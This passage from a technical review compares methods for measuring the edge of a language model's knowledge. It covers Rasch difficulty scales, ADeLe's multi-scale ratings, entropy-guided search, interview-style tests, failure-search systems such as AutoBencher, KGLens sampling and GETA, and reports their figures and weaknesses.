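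Yang and colleagues measured how often a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answers the hard one correctly. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, and Llama 2 7B averaged 65.5%. They say that a careful person would score 100%.

These failures are weaker evidence against a single scale than they seem. In maths, GPT-4 Turbo got 96.2% of all the easy questions right, and 96.8% of those whose harder version it could also solve. Most of the remaining failures could be the occasional slips that the Rasch model allows. All 19 models also did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones in all three subjects (maths, code and following instructions), so the order of difficulty seems to hold when a hard question contains the easy one.

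JudgeAgent's questions usually don't have this structure. The lunch question doesn't require the date when Pfizer gave up on Exubera, so a model that answers it correctly may still not know the date. After a model fails a hard question, an evaluator could ask an easier one about a fact that the hard one requires, to learn whether the model lacked the fact or had trouble using it.

Extra reasoning can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B got 11 right without extended reasoning but wrong with it. The model had solved only about 22 of the 339 questions without extended reasoning, so it lost around half of its correct answers. Some of those answers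 may have been lucky guesses, since the model gave them in about five tokens.

Park and colleagues also argue that models with similar scores can fail at opposite ends of human difficulty. Their measure compares how much extended reasoning reduces a model's failures on hard questions and on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored -4.0 and Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3, so the two models clearly gained from reasoning at different levels of difficulty. But this doesn't establish that their remaining mistakes are at opposite ends, because a model that improved most on hard questions may still fail those most often.

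### The case for a single scale

The best evidence that one scale is enough comes from the preprint by Truong and colleagues. They gave each language model a single ability score for all 22 datasets, then predicted held-out answers with an average AUC of 0.83. Using a separate score for each dataset raised the average only to 0.87.

The single ability therefore ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order 17% of the time, compared with 13% for separate abilities. Using separate abilities removes about a quarter of the errors, which is useful but hardly suggests that a general ability is meaningless.

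However, this AUC, like the published version's, depends heavily on the difficulty estimates, so it mainly shows that the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The separate abilities also distinguish only between datasets, so they wouldn't show that a model does well on common facts and badly on rare ones within the same medical exam.

Models agree especially closely on which questions are hard when a task involves no outside facts. In *RELIC* (2025), a model receives the rules of an invented language and must decide whether a string of words follows them. Most models had difficulty with the same languages and strings. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini were exceptions, probably because they accepted strings as valid too often.

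This agreement supports a scale of measured difficulty much more than JudgeAgent's labels. If most models don't know when Pfizer gave up on Exubera, calibration would rate that question as difficult, even though it takes no reasoning. JudgeAgent would still label it easy and award 1 point for a correct answer. The main problem with the three levels is therefore how JudgeAgent assigns them, and a tester could fix much of that problem by measuring difficulty from models' answers.

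Difficulty labels chosen by question writers are often weak predictors of model accuracy. The Korean examiners give harder questions more points, but among the 339 questions, these points explained only 5% of the variation in average model accuracy with extended reasoning, while the students' error rates explained 18%. Without extended reasoning, the figures were 15% and 27%. Strong models now get nearly all of these questions right (Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%), which leaves less variation for any label to explain.

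*EngTrace* (2025) compares "easy" and "advanced" engineering problems. All 11 models did worse on the advanced ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points. After a correction for testing many models, the difference was statistically significant for only one model by the main test. The number of steps in the solution was more informative than these labels, and each extra step raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 21%. At that rate, five extra steps would add about 1 unit of difficulty on the Rasch scale.

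Asking a language model to judge difficulty isn't a reliable alternative. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely matched their own success rates. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when models reason at length, their internal activity still reflects how hard a problem is for people, but their own chance of failure becomes harder to detect. The "hard" questions a model writes may therefore reflect what people find hard.

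### Several abilities at once

A tester can rate a question's separate demands instead of placing every question on one scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this with ADeLe, a system of 18 scales. These include five for knowledge of different fields, two for logical and quantitative reasoning, and one for how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for each level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

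In ADeLe, a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. To keep a question's other demands from affecting the result, ADeLe measures each ability using only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on the one being measured.

On these scales, the question about Exubera's date might need level 5 medical knowledge and no reasoning, while the one about lunch might need level 2 knowledge and level 3 reasoning. A model with level 3 knowledge and level 4 reasoning would probably fail the first and pass the second. One number for difficulty can't represent this, because a model with those two levels reversed would do better on the date question and worse on the lunch question.

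Results from 15 language models suggest that knowledge and reasoning are different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improved its logical and quantitative reasoning. If knowledge and reasoning were a single ability, increasing a model's size and training it to reason would each improve both.

ADeLe's ratings on 18 scales predicted which questions a model would get right with an AUC of 0.84, which fell to 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A version of Llama trained to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79. The comparison doesn't show that 18 scales are better than one, because neither of the methods compared with ADeLe used a single difficulty scale. Using only six of the scales gave similarly good predictions, so a practical test could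 probably use fewer than 18.

The social-science knowledge scale separated right answers from wrong ones least well, and success fell only gradually as questions demanded more of that knowledge. Whether a model knows a particular historical fact may depend more on how often the fact appeared in its training data than on how specialised the fact is.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* announced the publication of this work in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the announcement, claims about whether AI can reason contradict each other because the tests demand very different levels of the same abilities.

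### Separate estimates for each topic

A simpler remedy is to keep one ability scale but estimate the model's place on it separately for each topic. This would show when a model is strong in cardiology and weak in toxicology, but it would require enough answers on each topic for a separate estimate.

The tester can reduce that number by starting from the model's overall ability and moving the estimate for a topic only as far as the answers justify. Suppose a model's abilities on separate topics vary around its overall ability with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight on the answers from one topic is then roughly

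weight = information / (information + 1/0.5²)

A Rasch question provides at most 0.25 units of information, so the weight depends on the number of answers as follows.

| Answers on the topic | Weight on those answers | Weight on overall ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 74% | 26% |

If topics varied more, with a standard deviation of 1, six answers would get a weight of 60%. Separate estimates are therefore most useful for models with very uneven knowledge.

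A topic estimate still combines rare facts with common ones and recall with reasoning. Collecting 16 answers for each of the four types of insulin question, and doing the same for 50 topics, would take 3,200 questions.

### What six answers can show

JudgeAgent's small batches of questions, built around entities from the seeds, are a good way to investigate a particular mistake. For example, Shi and colleagues conclude from GLM4-Flash's repeated errors about duodenal injury that it understood the concept poorly. But each batch has at most three new questions, so the strength of that conclusion depends on how often the model fails elsewhere.

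Suppose a model has gaps in 5% of topics, where it gets only 10% of questions right. If it gets 90% right on all other topics, then after three wrong answers in a row on a topic, there is about a 97% chance that the topic is a gap. If it gets only 60% right elsewhere, the chance falls to about 37%, because the model is much more likely to miss three in a row on a topic without a gap. Small batches of questions are therefore better at finding isolated gaps in a strong model than at mapping what a weak model knows.

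The problem can be severe for weak models on difficult material. Llama3-8B answered 28% of its first new MultiHop-RAG questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would miss all three questions in about 37% of batches, even if all topics were equally hard for it. The calculation also assumes that the three questions test different facts. If they all depend on the same missing fact, three wrong answers are little more informative than one.

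JudgeAgent could combine batches that share an entity to get more answers on each topic. If "duodenal injury" came up in eight batches of two questions each, combining them would give the 16 answers needed to weight the topic and the model's overall ability equally. The evaluator could also use the context graph to count the passages that mention both each question's subject and its answer. That count would be only a rough measure of rarity, since the reference texts aren't the target model's training data, but it would let a tester check whether the "easy" questions a model missed were mostly about obscure facts.

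## How else can an evaluator search for the edge of a model's knowledge?

JudgeAgent chooses its next question by comparing a running score with two thresholds. Other evaluators base the choice on the target model's uncertainty, the content of its answers, its past failures, the links between facts, or an estimate of its ability. Some of these searches find questions on both sides of the knowledge boundary, while others collect only questions the model gets wrong.

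### Following the target's uncertainty

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Before each token, it assigns a probability P to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads those probabilities:

entropy = -Σ P × log(P)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is zero if one token gets all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely.

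Wang and Lu use entropy to steer Knowledge Boundary Discovery (KBD). A language model, GLM-4-9B, writes the questions, and an agent learns by trial and error which ones to ask:

1. The agent takes a topic and asks the target a random question.
2. KBD reads the target's token probabilities and calculates the entropy of the answer.
3. The agent earns a reward equal to the difference between this entropy and the previous answer's, whether the entropy rose or fell.
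4. It uses the reward to update its estimate of how valuable such a question is at that point in the conversation.
5. It usually asks the question with the highest estimated value next, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps exploring.
6. The episode ends when the entropy falls below a threshold or the agent has used up its questions.

Wang and Lu place a question inside the boundary if the entropy is at most 40 and beyond it if the entropy is at least 170. Over 2,000 answers clustered at these two ends, with only about 20% in between. The basic version of KBD searches for questions inside the boundary, because each episode ends at a confident answer. Rewarding high entropy instead sends the agent beyond the boundary, so KBD can find questions on both sides.

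Wang and Lu compared KBD's questions with KUQ, an existing set of answerable and unanswerable questions, by checking whether three small target models expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the target flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

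| Target | Equal error rate, KBD | Equal error rate, KUQ | F1, KBD | F1, KUQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B-Chat | 0.239 | 0.301 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.507 | 0.484 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.431 | 0.449 |

KBD's labels give similar results to KUQ's. Entropy also did better than seven other measures of confidence at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its balanced score on three existing datasets was between 66.6 and 70.2, compared with 61.5 to 63.1 for the best alternative and 50 for calling every question unanswerable.

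However, entropy measures a model's confidence, not its accuracy. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives the wrong answer, "Sydney", a probability of 95% and "Canberra" 5%. The entropy is only 0.29 bits. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "The city of Canberra" has an entropy of 1 bit, even though both answers are correct.

The length of an answer probably matters too. Even with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the entropy at one position can't exceed 16 bits, so values of 40 and 170 are presumably totals over the whole answer. At 0.5 per token, an answer of 80 tokens reaches 40 and one of 340 tokens reaches 170. KBD's examples fit this explanation. "Are there limits to human creativity?" and "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" both count as beyond the boundary, with entropies above 200. Both questions invite long answers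 with many acceptable wordings, and a model could discuss either well, so neither identifies a fact that the target lacks.

The reward also favours large changes between questions over small ones. Switching from an open-ended question to a simple one can earn about 180 points, while two questions close together on either side of the boundary earn almost nothing.

Finally, KBD requires the target model's token probabilities, which many commercial models provide only in part or not at all. An evaluator could instead measure how often the model's repeated answers agree, as Xu and colleagues do, but this also measures the model's confidence rather than whether its answers are true.

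### Following up on what the target said

A human interviewer who hears a vague answer asks about the vague part. In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, Kim and colleagues have GPT-4o do the same. GPT-4o modifies a benchmark question, puts it to the model being tested, and comments on any error without giving the answer away. The model can then revise its answer. Afterwards, GPT-4o asks follow-up questions, such as why the model took a certain step or what it can add about a fact it left out.

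The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Target | Original question, one try | Modified, first try | Second try | Third try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 25.4% | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.2% | 8.2% | 23.6% | 34.6% |

All three models did worse on the modified questions. Memorisation may explain part of that drop, but GPT-4o also marked the working more strictly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached the right answer through faulty steps on 3% of the problems. After two rounds of comments, every model did better than it had on the original questions. An evaluator who relied on a single attempt would therefore have placed many problems outside the boundary of a model's knowledge even though the model could solve them with a hint. A second try alone would produce some of the gain, though.

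Modifying the questions also reduced the effect of contamination. Versions of the model OLMoE trained on the test questions averaged 69% on the originals, compared with 8% for versions without that training. On the modified questions, the averages were 12% and 5%.

In principle, follow-up questions could show how far a model's understanding extends around each question. When GPT-4o was the model being tested, it answered 99% of follow-ups correctly after solving a mathematics problem and 17% after failing one. The 17% figure probably comes from few cases, because GPT-4o's overall accuracy on follow-ups was 93%, which is possible only if about 7% of them came after a failure. Yet it still had 36% of the problems wrong after three tries.

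*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns the whole test into a conversation that starts from a benchmark question and lasts up to five rounds. One copy of GPT-4 asks the questions, and another grades each response from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. The grader can end the conversation early if the model being tested drifts off topic or makes things up.

KIEval exposed memorisation in a model trained on test answers. Yu and colleagues included the answers to ARC-Challenge, part of the ARC science questions, in the pre-training of one copy of Llama 2 7B. That copy answered 76.8% of those questions correctly, against 52.8% for a normally trained copy, but its KIEval score was only 51.2, against 66.3. Among seven public models, Yi-6B had the highest average benchmark accuracy, 75.4%, but an unremarkable KIEval score of 74.3. Llama 2 70B had a lower accuracy,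 70.2%, but scored 81.1 on KIEval. Yu and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B was trained on some of the test questions.

KIEval's scores correlated at 0.81 with ratings by three human experts, so it grades conversations much as people do. But a model needs more than knowledge to score well. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 77.9, nearly 12 points more than the chat version that Yu and colleagues trained from the same base model. The two probably know much the same facts and differ mainly in how well they converse.

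Both systems record successes as well as failures, but neither sets a difficulty level. A follow-up can be easier or harder than the question before it, and nobody measures which. KIEval also gives less weight to later rounds, where the questions go deepest. In a five-round conversation, the first response counts 2.2 times as much as the last.

### Searching for failures

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) looks for whole topics that models do badly on. GPT-4 proposes five topics at a time, for eight rounds. For each topic, it reads relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions, which the model being tested answers without the articles. GPT-4 then uses the accuracy on every earlier topic to propose new ones that should be harder. For example, if the model scored 90% on major events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, GPT-4 might propose more topics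 like the history of science.

To keep the search away from trivia, Li and colleagues accept only topics whose Wikipedia page has at least 500,000 views. They choose the final topic by a weighted sum of three measures:

- difficulty, which is 1 minus the best model's accuracy
- separability, which is how widely the models' accuracies differ
- novelty, which is how poorly results on existing benchmarks predict the ranking of models on the new questions

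On history, the best model's accuracy was about 90% on the existing benchmark questions and 56% on AutoBencher's. When GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier accuracies, the best model's accuracy was 74%, so roughly half of the added difficulty came from adaptive search. The search also found gaps that were not visible in general scores. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

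Choosing the lowest-scoring of many topics exaggerates a model's weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 40 topics. With 50 questions per topic, the lowest score would be about 68% by chance alone. AutoBencher guards against this by writing a new, larger set of questions on the selected topic.

Bad questions are harder to exclude because they lower accuracy, so the search tends to select them. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the questions, and in 6.7% of the history questions. One printed example is "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?", with the expected answer "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". A model could know the geology and still get this wrong because of the wording.

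An evaluator can search more finely by using passages instead of topics. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) start with 40 random Wikipedia passages and have GPT-4o write and reword questions about each. If the model being tested misses more than half of the questions on a passage, the system retrieves similar passages and tests the model on those next. It drops a passage from the search if the model makes few errors on the passages it leads to.

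*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding patterns in a model's mistakes. The target model first answers an existing benchmark. A second model, the profiler, reads the target's right and wrong answers along with its written reasoning, guesses at a weakness and writes new questions to test that guess. The system keeps the questions the target gets wrong and groups them under short descriptions of the failures.

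These descriptions can be quite specific. For example, GPT-4o confused past law with present law, and o3-mini tended to accept a false claim if the question repeated it. Seeing the target's reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but generally didn't help it get the target to state falsehoods. Weaker models usually failed the questions that a strong model failed. Producing one profile, with around 50 successful questions, takes about a million input tokens.

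An evaluator can also find failures by raising the difficulty step by step. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, one agent writes a harder variant whenever the target model solves a problem. On the resulting problems, which involve spotting anomalies in a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 54.2%, GPT-4o 56.0% and o4-mini 57.1%. These models differ much more than that in general ability. The scores may be so close partly because the process keeps raising the difficulty until a model fails.

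### Why a collection of failures doesn't measure knowledge

An evaluator can find 50 failures in almost any model. This takes about 100 random questions if the model gets half of all questions right, and about 5,000 if it gets 99% right. A reader can't tell these two models apart from their 50 failures without knowing how many questions the evaluator asked.

An error rate is hard to interpret when an evaluator searches for errors. DeepSeek-V3 missed 26% of the questions that AutoBencher found and 42% of those found by Song and colleagues, although both systems drew on Wikipedia. The model knew the same amount in both cases, but the second system was better at finding its weak spots. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to interpret scores on questions chosen to be difficult for a model.

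Some of the failures may also be slips, meaning wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. Suppose a model always misses 50 of 1,000 questions and gets each of the other 950 right 95% of the time. After asking each question once, an evaluator would record about 98 failures, nearly half of them slips. If the evaluator asked those 98 questions again, the model would miss the 50 it always misses and only two or three of the others. The rewording by Song and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

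A search for failures and a calibrated adaptive test both give strong models hard questions, but only the adaptive test corrects for their difficulty. The simplest remedy is to add a random sample of questions to the search. If a model gets 85% of 200 random questions right, the tester can estimate its overall accuracy on that material with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and can use the search to learn where the model fails.

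Failure searches still help a developer who wants to know what to fix, because a clear description of a recurring mistake is more useful for that than a precise estimate of ability.

### Sampling facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as an "educated at" link from Barack Obama to Columbia University. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such a graph to choose which facts to test. The graph comes from Wikidata, a free database, and covers countries, films and American professional basketball.

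KGLens gives every fact a beta distribution, which describes how likely the target is to get that fact wrong. The distribution has two counts, one for failures and one for successes, and both start at 1. Each round then goes as follows:

1. KGLens draws a random failure probability from each fact's distribution.
2. It selects the 64 facts with the highest draws, and GPT-4 turns them into questions.
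3. The target answers, and KGLens adds 1 to the failure or success count of each fact.
4. It also adds to the counts of neighbouring facts, since a model that gets one fact wrong often lacks related ones.

With this method, called Thompson sampling, a fact with many failures usually gets a high draw, so KGLens returns to facts the model probably doesn't know. An untested fact has a wide distribution and sometimes gets a high draw too, which keeps the search from getting stuck in one area. In a simulation, KGLens estimated the hardest facts as accurately as 4.5 passes through the whole graph, with 65% of the computation.

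Unlike the failure searches, KGLens reports both what a model knows and what it doesn't. The table gives averages over the three subjects and two kinds of test, one with only yes/no questions and one that also includes open questions.

| Target | Right more often than wrong | Always right | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 57.8% | 20.9% |
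| Babbage-002 | 44.4% | 39.9% | 35.6% |

A fact can count as "always right" after a single correct answer, so the label can be weak evidence that the model knows it. Each test had 60 rounds of 64 questions, or 3,840 in total, while the country graph alone had 7,844 facts. The sampling rule makes this worse, because a correct guess on a yes/no question makes KGLens less likely to test that fact again and expose the guess. After a wrong guess, KGLens is more likely to test the fact again, and a later lucky guess removes it from the "never right" group.

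KGLens tested Babbage-002, an old model that did little better than guessing, on yes/no questions about countries. It recorded the model as always right on 54% of the facts and never right on 25%. The two figures should be equal for a pure guesser if the evaluator asks about every fact equally often. A tester could correct much of this imbalance by asking about each apparently known fact two or three more times before reporting it.

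The graph also limits what KGLens can test. Each question covers a single link, so it can show whether a model knows where Obama studied but not whether the model can combine several facts. Zheng and colleagues leave questions that cross several links to future work. The questions are fairly reliable. In a check of 300, human judges agreed with KGLens on both the question's clarity and the grading 95.7% of the time.

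### Writing questions to match an ability estimate

Generative evolving testing, or GETA, comes closest to combining JudgeAgent's generated questions with a calibrated scale. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, built it to test whether models avoid biased, unethical and toxic responses, so the "ability" it measures is conformity to values, not knowledge. The procedure for measuring knowledge would be much the same.

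GETA begins with 5,000 existing questions for each of the three kinds of problem. From eight models' answers, it learns to estimate both the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. It also trains Llama-3-8B to write a question of any requested difficulty. Each of the ten rounds then has five steps:

1. GETA sets the requested difficulty equal to the target's estimated ability, where an answer is most informative.
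2. The generator writes 100 new questions for that target.
3. All eight models answer them, and GETA estimates each question's actual difficulty from the answers.
4. It updates the target's ability using the ten questions closest to the requested difficulty.
5. It collects questions that missed the request by more than 0.5 units and uses them to retrain the generator.

In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on an ethics question of difficulty 0.74, and its estimated ability rose to 1.51. The next question had a difficulty of 1.28, a little easier than requested. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mixed answers to it, and the estimate fell to 1.41. It then did badly on a question of difficulty 1.01, and the estimate fell to 0.81.

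JudgeAgent's three-level rule awards points by the requested difficulty level, even if a "hard" question turns out to be easy. GETA scores such a question by its measured difficulty and uses the gap between requested and measured difficulty to train its generator. Truong and colleagues trained their generator using only predicted difficulties.

Measuring difficulty this way takes at least 64,000 answers for each kind of problem. Ten rounds of 100 questions for each of eight models make 8,000 questions, and all eight models answer each one. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues describe the test as using about 150 questions per model. Eight models is also a small number for measuring difficulty.

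The evidence for GETA is encouraging but offers little support for generating questions in itself. Jiang and colleagues measured how well GETA's scores agreed with public safety leaderboards and with results on other questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Version | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Full GETA | 0.875 |
| Generator not retrained during the test | 0.868 |
| Stored questions instead of generated ones | 0.859 |
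| Simpler method of estimating ability and difficulty | 0.488 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the statistical model, which estimates ability and difficulty from few answers. Generating questions added less than 0.02. On questions from unfamiliar sources, the version with stored questions did slightly better than full GETA (0.834 against 0.793). With only eight models, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

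Generated questions may be more useful when stored ones have leaked or become too easy. To test knowledge with GETA, though, an evaluator would also have to supply correct answers. A model with 8 billion parameters can't reliably write questions at the edge of a frontier model's knowledge and answer them correctly. It would need reference texts, as JudgeAgent's question writer does.

### The methods compared

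| Method | Signal for the next question | Access needed | Output | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge Boundary Discovery | Entropy of the answer | Token probabilities | Questions on both sides of the boundary | Confuses confidence with correctness |
| LLM-as-an-Interviewer | Errors and gaps in the answer | Text of answers | Successes and failures, with scores before and after feedback | No scale of difficulty |
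| KIEval | Conversation so far | Text of answers | Average quality of responses, good and bad | Mixes knowledge with conversational skill |
| AutoBencher | Accuracy on earlier topics | Text of answers from several models | Topics with many failures | Favours topics with faulty questions |
| Song and colleagues' search | Similarity to passages that caused errors | Text of answers and a large reference collection | Passages with many failures | Error rate depends on the search |
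| Task elicitation | Past mistakes and written reasoning | Text of answers, and reasoning where available | Descriptions of failures | Discards successes |
| KGLens | Results on a fact and its neighbours | Text of answers and a knowledge graph | Facts on both sides of the boundary | Too few questions per fact |
| GETA | Estimated ability | Text of answers from a panel of models | A position on a continuous scale, from successes and failures | Needs many answers, and tests values instead of knowledge |
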